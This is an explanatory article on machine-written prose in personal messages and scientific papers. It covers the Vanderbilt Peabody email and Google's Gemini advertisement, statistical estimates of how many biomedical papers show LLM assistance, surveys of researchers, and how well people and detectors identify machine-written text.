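# Machine-written prose in scientific papers and personal messages: evidence, disclosure and regret

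## What is at issue when a machine writes in a person's name?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, in November 2022, people have used LLMs to help write much that they sign themselves. Scientists use them for papers and referee reports, and other people use them for emails, apologies, thank-you notes and letters of condolence. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Scientific papers and personal messages are very different kinds of writing, but readers of both usually assume that the person whose name is on the text wrote it. Most disputes about machine help arise because readers draw conclusions about that person from the text.

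An early dispute concerned an email about the February 2023 shooting at Michigan State University, in which a gunman killed three students and injured five others. The Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, sent the email to its community on 16 February. Signed by two deans and a graduate student, it called for a safe and inclusive campus. Small print at the bottom carried a credit in the style academics use to cite a private conversation: "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023." The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, was the first to report on it, in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). Nicole Joseph, one of the two deans, apologised on 17 February for "poor judgment" and wrote that using ChatGPT at such a time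 "contradicts the values that characterize Peabody College". The Los Angeles Times, in *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), confirmed the wording of the credit and reported that both deans had stepped back from their duties in the office while the university investigated.

The email was weak regardless of who wrote it. It referred to "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been one, and apart from a single mention of Peabody it contained nothing particular to Vanderbilt. The television station 6abc noted that it also lacked a list of campus resources for students who needed help. The students who spoke to The Vanderbilt Hustler, however, complained mostly about the use of ChatGPT. Samuel Lu, a sophomore, found it hard to take the message seriously because the sender had not taken the time to put genuine thoughts and feelings into words.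 Joseph Sexton, a senior, thought the email wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". People outside the office could not tell how much ChatGPT had written, because Nicole Joseph, one of the signatories, did not answer when ABC News asked how much of the text a person had paraphrased. A reader who commented under the Hustler article disagreed with the students, calling it "a significant leap" to infer from a ChatGPT starting point that the signatories did not care.

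Google met a similar reaction over a much lighter matter. During the 2024 Olympics it ran "Dear Sydney", a television advertisement in which a father asks its chatbot, Gemini, to help his young daughter write to her hero, the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. According to Fortune (2024), he asks that the letter tell Sydney "how inspiring she is" and mention that the girl plans to break her world record one day. Shelly Palmer, a professor of media at Syracuse University, called it "one of the most disturbing commercials I've ever seen". Google replied that it had meant to show Gemini supplying a starting point or an early draft, but it took the advertisement out of its Olympic rotation about a week after the first broadcast, as Webster (2024) reported in *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*. The critics may not have spoken for the ordinary viewer. Google had tested the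 advertisement beforehand with good results, and the tracking firm System1 gave it 4.4 out of a possible 5.9. Still, the critics disliked it strongly, although nothing in the girl's letter would have been false.

### How the programs write, and how much they do

Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, compares an LLM to the predictive text on a phone, which is a fair first approximation. The model computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could follow the text so far. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it.

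Unless the user has connected it to a mailbox or some other record, a language model's only information about the particular occasion is the request and whatever the user pastes in with it. The rest of the text comes from what texts of that kind usually contain. A user who types one line about a campus shooting will probably get back what institutions usually write about campus shootings. That would explain the vagueness of the Peabody email, though the office never said what it had typed. Weirich points out that the ordinary procedure is not so different: a member of staff looks up similar letters and drafts a new one based on them, and colleagues edit it lightly before it goes out.

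How much the program contributes varies widely. Suppose a biologist is writing up an experiment in English, her second language. She might only ask a chatbot whether her second paragraph is clear and then fix it herself, so that none of the program's words reach the page. She might have it correct her mistakes with articles and verb endings. She might write the whole paper in Portuguese and have the program translate it. She might ask it to rewrite a clumsy paragraph, in which case the program chooses the words, the order and often the emphasis, and she has to check that the paragraph still makes the claim she meant. She might hand over her results and a page of notes and ask for a draft, leaving the program to write the sentences and connect the points. Or she might type a single line asking for a discussion section on her topic, in which case the program supplies the points too.

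The proportion of machine-chosen words does not rise steadily along this scale. Translation replaces every word, yet most people would say that the translated paper is hers, because she worked out everything in it. A one-line request can produce a text of the same length that contains none of her own thinking. How much of the thinking the signatory did before the program began is a more useful measure, though readers can seldom judge this from the finished page.

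Publishers have tried to draw firmer lines. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, sorts the possible uses of AI into nine classes in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). One class is tidying the language of a text "written primarily by humans", and another is translating an author's own manuscript. A third, drafting, covers both text generated from a prompt and any use of a tool to "significantly expand on or rewrite" what the author wrote. Under this scheme, the biologist who asked for a better paragraph may be closer to the one who asked for a whole section than to the one who had her grammar corrected. That depends largely on the meaning of "significantly", which the association leaves to publishers to interpret.

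Researchers seem to object more to AI the more of the writing it does. *Nature* surveyed 5,000 of them, and according to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?*, 90 percent accepted AI for editing or translating, while 65 percent accepted it for writing all or part of a paper. Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* reports that 28 percent said they had used it for editing, and around 8 percent for writing a first draft, for translating a paper or for summarising other people's articles. These self-reports are a poor guide to how much of the literature is machine-assisted.

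Modest kinds of help are also common outside science. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of a large study of ChatGPT conversations, shows that about two-thirds of writing requests asked the program to work on text the user already had. David Deming, an economist who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of this "writing" consists of jobs such as summarising a document, critiquing an opinion piece or cutting 1,000 words to 800. However, these are counts of requests, and an edit can leave very little of the original text.

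The research field that studies such help is older than ChatGPT. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gave the field its name and usual definition: communication between people in which a program acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to serve that person's goals. The definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri, which represent nobody, and the paper also sets aside algorithms that only rank or filter what other people have written. Its main examples are the short replies that Gmail suggests under an incoming email. Among the dimensions it proposes for comparing such systems are magnitude, the extent of the changes, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message, and autonomy, the degree to which the program acts without supervision. These two can vary separately: a person may read and approve every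 line of a letter that a program wrote from scratch, while a phone may correct a single word without its owner noticing. A scientific paper redrafted by an LLM also fits the definition, although research under this name has mostly concerned messages, profiles and conversations.

### Content and signal

A text has content, which tells the reader something about the world, and it also gives the reader evidence about whoever wrote it. Researchers call this evidence a signal, meaning something observable from which a reader infers something hidden, such as care, effort or skill. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a friend's hasty message, full of typing errors, which may be annoying and hard to follow even though the reader still sees the friend as caring. They also observe that people trust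 a colleague who thanks the cleaning staff unprompted, but doubt the warmth of a manager who does so only after a reminder from the personnel department. The two may use identical words, so people are judging them by what it took to produce those words.

Some signals are stronger than others, and psychologists call this strength diagnosticity: how well a piece of behaviour separates one kind of person from another. Khadpe and colleagues use a measure from 1987. Participants rate, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to behave in a certain way, and then how likely a cold person would be to do the same. The score for warmth is

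warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating).

Suppose people rate how likely a warm sender and a cold sender are to send an apology, and give them 8 and 2. The score is 8/(8+2), or 0.8, and the apology is good evidence of warmth. If people think a cold sender is just as likely to send it, the ratings are 8 and 8, the score is 0.5, and the apology is no evidence either way. When a program lets an indifferent sender produce the same note as a devoted one, with the same small effort, the score should fall towards 0.5. This is the simplest explanation of why machine help might matter to a recipient who objects to nothing in the message.

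Whether readers reason this way is an empirical question. Hancock and colleagues suggested that features of style might stop being useful evidence about the sender as recipients learn that programs shape them, or that recipients might keep holding the sender responsible for everything, much as they blame a writer for spelling mistakes and not the spellchecker that missed them.

Polishing a message with a language model can also preserve its content while weakening its social signals, whether or not a reader suspects a machine. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this on messages that people had rated for hostility, politeness and other social qualities, and on others sorted by topic and sentiment. Four small, openly available models polished each message in response to the kind of request a user might type. In one online comment, "some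 drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Chen and Chen then trained a classifier, a program that predicts the ratings and categories from the wording. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, changing about 36 percent of the words, the classifier identified topic and sentiment about as well as before, but it kept only 42 percent of its ability to rank messages by hostility and 67 percent for politeness. Retraining it on polished text recovered only 39 percent of the lost hostility signal, because messages that had differed widely in hostility were now nearly the same. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21 percent of the words but weakened the signals far less, so rewording alone does not explain the loss.

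The experiment has limits. It used programs as readers, and the lightest editor of the four models, which changed only a tenth of the words, preserved nearly every signal. Polishing also preserved empathy well, so the results give no reason to think that a polished condolence note reads as colder. But they show that one edit can preserve a message's subject while removing much of the evidence about its sender's state.

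How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the text. People read the methods section of a scientific paper mostly for details such as the dose, the number of patients and the temperature. If these are correct and complete, it makes little difference who wrote the sentences, although a muddled account may well make a reader doubt the laboratory. A condolence note gives the bereaved little information, and is worth having because somebody took the time to write it. Any real content, such as a memory of the person who died, is something a program could not have supplied on its own.

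Readers use other texts both for their content and as evidence that the writer has thought about it. In a paper's discussion section, authors say what their results mean, and the reader also takes the section as evidence that they have thought about what could be wrong with those results. An editor can check each criticism in a referee's report, but asked for the report to get the judgement of an expert who has read the manuscript. A program may produce sensible criticisms without any expert having read it. The Peabody email also belongs in this group. An email with the right facts and a list of counselling services would have been more useful to students, but Lu's complaint would still have applied.

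### Why people use the tools, and what worries others

People presumably use machines to write for them most often to save time. Smart replies are meant to make answering email quicker, and a researcher with a deadline can use a program to shorten an abstract in seconds. For people who work in a second language, the help can determine whether others consider their writing at all. Hancock and colleagues noted that people widely accept machine translation and autocorrection, which aim for clarity, but were less sure how people would react to programs that improve the impression a sender makes.

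Some people have trouble writing for reasons other than language. Writing may be slow or painful for someone with dyslexia or an injured hand. Weirich argues that a taboo on visibly formulaic messages puts neurodivergent people at a disadvantage, since explicit social scripts can suit them better. Weirich also mentions people for whom writing a letter of sympathy would reopen an old trauma, and people who feel unable to say what the other person deserves to hear. For this last group, seeking help may be a way of taking care.

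The worries concern content as well as signal. A model can produce false statements in confident prose, including what the STM Association calls "plausible-sounding references that do not exist". It can also change a writer's meaning. In one example from *Stance Drift* (2026), AI mediation turned agreement with "The use of AI should be abandoned" into strong disagreement. Careful checking may catch such changes, but it uses up some of the time that the program was supposed to save.

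The most obvious worry about machine-written prose as a signal is that readers will credit the signatory with effort, skill or feeling that was never there. Weirich adds that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, so someone who has a machine write the note leaves part of the thanking undone. Whether that makes the message wrong is a separate question. Others worry that writers may lose the practice of working out what they think. Hancock and colleagues describe an experiment on Airbnb, the home-rental site, that led them to expect that when human and machine-written profiles are mixed, people will trust a profile less if they believe a machine wrote it. That suspicion can also harm a host who wrote the profile unaided.

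## How much scientific writing is machine-assisted, and how is that known?

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* reported that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 did so. Because declarations are rare and surveys depend on who answers and what they will admit to, most estimates are based on the wording of the papers. They count LLM-assisted text, meaning text in which a language model drafted, rewrote, translated or polished at least some part. A paper with one rewritten paragraph can therefore count alongside one whose whole discussion section was written by a model.

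Vocabulary is poor evidence about a single paper but can be good evidence about a very large collection. Scientists used the word "potential" long before ChatGPT existed, so its presence in one abstract, the summary at the head of a paper, proves nothing about how the author wrote it. But in 2024 the share of biomedical abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend of earlier years had predicted. With more than a million new abstracts a year, chance moves such a share by only about a twentieth of a point, so something else put the word into more than 50,000 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. That number is fairly certain, although nobody can identify the individual abstracts. Epidemiologists reason in the same way about a pandemic when they compare a year's deaths with the number that earlier years would predict, which can show a clear excess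 even when the cause of many individual deaths is in doubt.

### Marker words

The figure for "potential" comes from Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, who took their method from studies of excess deaths during Covid. They collected 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each of about 26,700 words, they extended the 2021 and 2022 trend to 2024 and compared the projection with actual use that year. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in nearly 14 times as many.

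Scientific vocabulary changes even without language models, so they ran the same comparison for every year back to 2013. "Ebola" surged in 2015, "zika" in 2017, and "coronavirus", "lockdown" and "remdesivir" during the pandemic. Almost all the words in these earlier surges named research subjects, and most were nouns. In 2024, 454 words surged, compared with 190 at the pandemic's peak in 2021. Of the 454, 379 were style words such as "delves", two-thirds of them verbs. Style words can appear in a paper on any subject, so a new research topic doesn't explain their rise. The 379 have since served as marker words, meaning ordinary words that became much more frequent once language models were in wide use.

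Kobak and colleagues then used the excess to estimate the minimum share of machine-assisted abstracts. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer marker words was 13.6 percentage points above the expected level. For a group of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "within", the excess was 13.4 points. They averaged the two to get a lower bound of 13.5 percent for 2024. They thought the true figure might be above 30 percent, because their estimates already reached that level in the groups of papers where LLM use was easiest to detect.

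### From an excess to a lower bound

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, developed a method that gets much closer to the true share and applied it to whole papers. They used PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full biomedical papers, and kept 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 that had Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections. For each marker word, they measured the share of papers containing it at least once, fitted a straight line to the shares from 2018 to 2022, and extended the line to the end of 2025. The extended line estimates how common the word would have been if ChatGPT had not been released.

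The calculation needs four quantities. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain the word, and *p* the share that would contain it without LLMs, read off the extended line. Let *s* be the share of papers with LLM assistance, which is the unknown, and *m* the share of those assisted papers that contain the word. The papers are a mixture of unassisted and assisted ones, so

q = (1 − s) × p + s × m.

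Solving for *s* gives

s = (q − p) ÷ (m − p).

Nobody can observe *m*, because nobody knows which papers are the assisted ones. But *m* is a share, so it cannot be larger than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the divisor as large as it can be and the result as small as it can be, which leaves a lower bound:

s ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p).

For example, half of all abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", so *q* is 0.50. The extended line gave 0.33 for *p*, so the bound is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25 percent.

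Counting the abstracts that lack the word "these" gives the same result. Of every 100 abstracts, 50 lacked it, and unassisted authors leave it out 67 times in 100. Seventy-five unassisted abstracts would account for all 50, so no more than 75 could have been unassisted and at least 25 must have had help. The older method, which subtracted 0.33 from 0.50, would have given only 17 percent because it missed every assisted abstract whose author would have written "these" anyway.

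Even 25 percent is only a lower bound, because it assumes that every assisted abstract contains "these", which is plainly false. If 60 percent of them did, the exact formula would give 0.17 ÷ 0.27, or 63 percent. To tighten the bound, Holzwarth and colleagues needed a marker that nearly every assisted paper contains, so they treated many marker words as a single word and counted a paper if it contained any of them. As the list grows, *m* gets closer to 1, and it matters less that nobody can observe its exact value.

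A list of marker words can also be too long. If nearly every unassisted paper also contains at least one of the words, *p* approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero, and small errors change the result greatly. So they sorted the marker words by frequency and built 19 lists, each starting with the rarest words and extending to a different frequency cut-off. They discarded any list whose standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, exceeded 2.5 percentage points, and took the highest bound among the rest. For the list that gave this bound, *q* was usually close to 1, so they treated the bound as an estimate of the share itself. Taking the highest of several uncertain numbers must bias the estimate upward, but the limit on the standard error keeps the bias small.

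They tested the procedure on 100,000 simulated documents, each represented by which of 500 words it contained. Every word had one frequency in human writing and another, one and a half to six times as high, in LLM writing, and the two kinds of document were mixed in known proportions. The procedure recovered the right proportion to within two percentage points at every value from none to all, while the simple difference in frequency gave a figure that was far too low. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works. But the human frequencies were already in the data, so the test did not involve extending a trend, and it cannot show whether a trend line through 2018 to 2022 still describes unassisted writers in 2025.

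### The results for biomedical papers

By this method, 19 percent of biomedical papers showed signs of LLM-assisted writing in 2023, 52 percent in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025. In December 2025 the figure was 89 percent, with a standard error of three points. For abstracts, it was 68 percent that month and 31 percent for 2024 as a whole. The 2024 figure for abstracts is close to what Kobak and colleagues had suspected, though their own method could establish only a minimum of 13.5 percent.

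The 89 percent is the share of papers with signs of LLM assistance anywhere in the text, not the share of text that was assisted. Longer texts are more likely to be counted, so Holzwarth and colleagues also compared random passages of 255 words, the typical length of an abstract, from each part of the papers. In December 2025 they found signs of assistance in 68 percent of passages from the Discussion, 67 percent of abstracts, 59 percent of passages from the Introduction, 46 percent from the Results and 32 percent from the Methods. Of passages drawn from anywhere in the paper, 40 percent showed signs. The estimate for whole Methods sections was 54 percent, so authors seem to use the tools on only parts of the section.

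That ordering is roughly what one would expect. A Methods section consists largely of doses, instruments and settings that the author has to supply, and laboratories often reuse wording from one paper to the next. The Discussion is continuous argument, which is harder to write, especially in a second language. LLM help is therefore most common in the section that tells readers the most about the writer's thinking.

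The differences between countries are larger still. Holzwarth and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its first author's institution and estimated that 85 percent of 2025 papers from South Korea were LLM-assisted, as were 82 percent from China and 80 percent from Taiwan. Their estimates were 39 percent for the United States and 28 percent for the United Kingdom, the lowest of the 20 countries they compared. The combined estimate was 37 percent for the countries they classed as mainly English-speaking (Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, the United States and, more debatably, South Africa) and 72 percent for the rest of the world.

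Language is the obvious explanation for the difference between countries, and the vocabulary data support it. The country comparison used one fixed list of 251 marker words. In 2022, 92 percent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of them, against 79 percent of papers from elsewhere, since words such as "invaluable" and "exacerbating" come more easily to a fluent writer. By 2025 the gap had almost closed, at 96 and 95 percent.

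The estimates for English-speaking countries are also the least secure. Even without machine help, 92 percent of papers contain a marker word, which leaves little room to detect an effect. The standard error is 7 points for the United Kingdom and 11 for Australia. The fixed list also gives lower estimates in general, with 68 percent for the whole collection in 2025 compared with 77 percent from the best list. Kobak and colleagues suggested that native speakers may use the programs as often as everyone else but notice the unnatural words and remove them. If so, some of the difference between 37 and 72 percent reflects how well authors edit the output, but nobody has yet measured how much.

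### Why other counts come out lower

Most other published estimates are far below 89 percent. A good part of the difference comes from the period each estimate covers, because use has grown so fast that a figure for early 2024 is out of date for 2025. Much of the rest comes from what each researcher counted.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated the share of machine-written sentences in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. The papers came from the Nature group of journals and from two preprint servers, arXiv and bioRxiv, which are public archives where researchers post papers before or without peer review. The researchers used a mixture model, which requires samples of human and machine writing. The human samples were papers from 2020. For the machine samples, they had an LLM reduce human paragraphs to outlines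 and then write full paragraphs from them, which changed the wording but kept the content nearly the same. They then worked out which blend of the two best matched the sentences in later papers. For example, if a word occurs in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of machine sentences and 2 percent of sentences in the later papers, the blend is a quarter machine-written. The model does this for the whole vocabulary at once.

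According to the model, an LLM had substantially modified 22.5 percent of the sentences in computer science abstracts in September 2024, compared with 8.9 percent in abstracts from the Nature journals and 7.7 percent in mathematics abstracts. These are shares of sentences, so they don't show how many papers were affected. A figure of 20 percent could mean that a fifth of authors had their whole abstracts rewritten, or that nearly every author had one sentence in five rewritten. Light correction barely changes the estimate, which rose by about one percentage point when Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread a set of abstracts. The method's error was less than 3.5 percentage points on artificial mixtures, but it tends to underestimate the share when the true share is high.

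The weak point of a mixture model is its machine-written sample, because the researcher has to guess which program authors use and what they ask it to do. Holzwarth and colleagues give the example of two teams that applied this kind of model to computer science abstracts from early 2024. Liang's group estimated 18 percent, while Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated 35 percent. The marker-word method avoids this guess but relies on extending the earlier trend in word use.

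Liang and colleagues nonetheless found, as the biomedical studies did, more modification in abstracts, introductions and conclusions than in sections on methods and experiments. Also in line with those studies, they found more of it in biology preprints from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and Britain. In computer science, however, the regions ended up at similar levels, so there must be reasons for using an LLM besides a weak command of English. Time pressure may be one. Computer scientists who had posted three or more preprints as first author in a year had modified text in 22.9 percent of abstract sentences, against 20.0 percent for those who had posted fewer.

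In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, Siler (2026) scored the full text of 7.3 million journal articles from four large publishers, across many disciplines, by how densely they used 228 words whose frequency rose sharply after 2022. By this measure, LLMs had influenced 12 percent of articles in 2023 and 57 percent in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues think this estimate is also too low. The method compares the spread of scores before and after 2022 and in effect treats only the part that no longer overlaps as machine-influenced, so it misses assisted papers with modest scores that many unaided authors also reach. The collections also differ, so part of the gap between 57 percent and the 77 percent for biomedicine may reflect real differences between fields. Siler found large differences between fields, and higher rates at lower-ranked universities than at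 elite ones.

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) makes a cautious estimate that also covers all disciplines. Gray searched the full texts in Dimensions, a research database, for articles with at least two of eight marker words, such as "pivotal" and "noteworthy". His baseline assumed that the fastest growth in any year between 2017 and 2022 would have continued, which allows generously for ordinary change. Even so, 2024 had about 731,000 more such articles than expected, or 12 percent of the year's output. As a check, he ran the same search on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect LLMs to overuse, and found no excess. The growth was steepest in engineering, where articles with the marker words became 3.7 times as common as before 2023, and weakest in philosophy, history and law, at about 1.3 times. Gray suggests that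 scholars are more reluctant to delegate their writing when their argument depends closely on the prose.

The lowest recent figure for biomedicine comes from an AI detector, a program that judges whether a given text was written by a language model. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She (2026) ran a detector called Pangram over 5,077 papers from 2025 in 13 well-known journals, leaving out their Methods sections. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4 percent of them. The reliability of such verdicts on single texts is a separate question, but the detector flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. The countries fell into the familiar order, with 32 percent of papers flagged from South Korea, 26 percent from China and 7.4 percent from the United States. The overall figure may understate LLM use in biomedicine, because the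 detector would often miss passages that an LLM drafted and an author reworked, and because the 13 journals include highly selective ones such as *Nature* and *Cell*, which contained very little flagged text.

| Study | Material | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Minimum share of abstracts, from the excess of marker words | 13.5% |
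| Gray | Articles in all fields, 2024 | Surplus of articles with two or more marker words | 12% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science preprints, September 2024 | Share of abstract sentences that an LLM substantially modified | 22.5% |
| Siler | Articles from four publishers, 2025 | Share of articles with an unusual density of marker words | 57% |
| Richard She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Share with at least one passage that a detector classed as AI-written | 12.4% |
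| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | Share with signs of LLM assistance anywhere in the text | 77% |

The two biomedical figures for 2025 can both be right if most authors use an LLM to rework occasional sentences and far fewer leave whole passages as the LLM wrote them.

### What researchers report

Surveys offer a check that does not depend on vocabulary, and those from 2025 agree reasonably well with the vocabulary-based estimates. The academic publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that 84 percent used AI tools in some way and that 62 percent used them for research and publication tasks, up from 45 percent a year earlier. Holzwarth and colleagues cite Wiley's fuller report, in which more than 70 percent said they used LLMs for help with writing, although only 341 to 557 people answered the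 relevant questions. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports that 69 percent of 1,017 researchers surveyed by the publisher Springer Nature in 2025 used AI often or occasionally in research or publishing. The most common uses were translation and summarising, followed closely by writing and editing manuscripts.

Surveys and text analysis agree less well for 2024. In *Nature*'s survey that spring, 28 percent of researchers said they had used AI to edit their papers, whereas marker words suggest that 52 percent of that year's biomedical papers had some assistance. Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that people under-report. Another, simpler reason is that surveys count people while text analysis counts papers. Most biomedical papers have several authors, and one who uses a chatbot is enough to leave a trace. If two people write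 a paper and each independently has a 28 percent chance of using an LLM, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.72², or 48 percent. Real co-authors probably share habits, which would lower this number, and some of those who answered yes may have used AI only once. Still, the calculation shows that a survey figure of 28 percent and a paper figure near 50 percent need not conflict.

Surveys also indicate how researchers use LLMs, which word counts cannot. Of the 816 researchers who answered one survey between late 2023 and spring 2024, half said they had used an LLM to fix grammar or rephrase text, and 21 percent said they had used one to draft paragraphs from their ideas.

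### How far to trust the 89 percent

The estimate assumes that unaided authors' use of marker words has followed the extended trend. Researchers who read LLM prose every day may begin to write like it without any help, and Holzwarth and colleagues mention evidence that this is happening in speech. If they do, the true *p* is higher than the line predicts, and the calculation overestimates how much writing is machine-assisted.

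A small change in how people write without LLMs would lower the estimate considerably. With the fixed list of 251 words, the estimate of 68 percent for 2025 implies that about 84 percent of papers would have contained a marker word without LLMs, while 95 percent did. If unaided writers have picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise the 84 to 90, the bound falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 50 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that such borrowing is smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing with LLMs, which seems plausible for the first two or three years after ChatGPT's release. It will become less plausible every year, and the same problem affects every method that compares recent papers with older ones.

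Some authors avoid the marker words instead of imitating them. Researchers published the first lists of these words in March and April 2024, and the press reported them. According to Gray, several of the most widely reported words then abruptly stopped rising in new preprints, while less famous ones such as "additionally" and "crucial" kept rising. Some authors had presumably learned that "delve" is bad style, and others may have been hiding the help they had. Avoidance removes markers from assisted papers, so the lower bound falls further below the true share but remains valid, whereas imitation can push it above the true share.

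The sample also limits the claim. PubMed Central's open-access papers are not all of biomedicine, and filtering for the four customary sections left 1.6 million of 7.1 million papers. Kobak and colleagues found much stronger signs of machine assistance in 2024 abstracts from MDPI and Frontiers, two publishers of large open-access journals, than in those from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* (about 20 percent against 7). The share of machine-assisted papers may therefore be higher in an open-access collection than in the whole literature. But papers often appear six to twelve months after they are written, so the December 2025 figure mostly describes writing from the first half of that year, and practice has probably changed since.

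Finally, "signs of LLM-assisted writing" covers very different amounts of help. If a chatbot only corrects grammar, it adds no marker words, so the paper will usually count as unassisted. If it rewrites a paragraph, it may add several, and the paper then counts the same as one that a chatbot wrote entirely from a one-line prompt. Gray makes the same point about his own method and expects that most uses are innocuous polishing or translation. The evidence on fully machine-written papers is so far consistent with this, since six of the 5,077 papers that Richard She screened appeared to be machine-written throughout.

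## Can a reader tell whether one particular text is machine-written?

Holzwarth and colleagues used marker words to estimate that language models helped write most biomedical papers published in 2025, but their method cannot identify which ones. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular manuscript, essay or letter of condolence is machine-written has to judge that text alone, by eye or with an AI detector. Most people judge badly by eye. The best detectors now do well when a model wrote the whole text, but much less well when a person and a model wrote it together, which is probably the more common case in science.

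### Human readers

The best-known experiments on human readers predate ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a person or a program had written short self-presentations like those in online profiles. Across six experiments, the 4,600 participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance, according to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). They took first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, but the machine-written profiles contained these just as often. A program that exploited such cues could produce profiles that seemed "more human than human".

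Later tests have also mostly found that ordinary readers struggle to recognise machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and rated the machine-written ones no differently from the rest, even when the model was small and freely available. Knowing the genre helps only a little. In a test covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of machine-written academic texts and 64 percent of human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in one branch of computer science did not do significantly better than chance on research abstracts.

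People who write with chatbots every day seem to be much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read articles, half of them from American newspapers and magazines and half written by a model to the same headlines. The four who did not use LLMs for writing called 57 percent of the machine-written articles machine-written, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, and were confident throughout. The five who used LLMs constantly for writing and editing caught 93 percent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. When these five voted on 300 articles, some of which a model had reworded to escape detection, the majority was wrong once. The five most often cited vocabulary, then sentence patterns such as "not only ... but also".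 They also noticed invented quotations in which every expert talked alike.

Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, especially since Russell and colleagues selected for it. After one daily user scored almost perfectly, they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The skill can also become outdated. One of the five caught at least 87 percent of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 percent of those from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model whose contractions and slang seemed human to this reader. Teachers and editors also usually read alone, so they can't rely on a majority vote. Individually, the five readers falsely flagged between 1 and 12 percent of the human-written articles.

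Admissions officers are a more typical case. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, gave five officers 100 real essays from applicants to an American master's programme in public policy. The detector GPTZero had classed half of the essays as machine-written. Shown one essay from each half, an officer would have found the one GPTZero had flagged more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, well above chance. But of the essays the officers thought were probably machine-written, GPTZero had classed about a third as human.

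### What AI detectors measure, and how often they are wrong

A detector gives each text a score and labels it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each word is according to a language model, given the words before it. Models tend to produce likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity. The research institute Epoch AI describes GPTZero as a detector that measures perplexity and how much it varies over the text. Pangram, the detector that Richard She ran on biomedical papers, is instead a classifier trained on examples.

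A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of machine-written texts that it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) therefore suggest in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that an institution first decide what false-alarm rate it can tolerate, say 0.5 percent, and then set the threshold to match.

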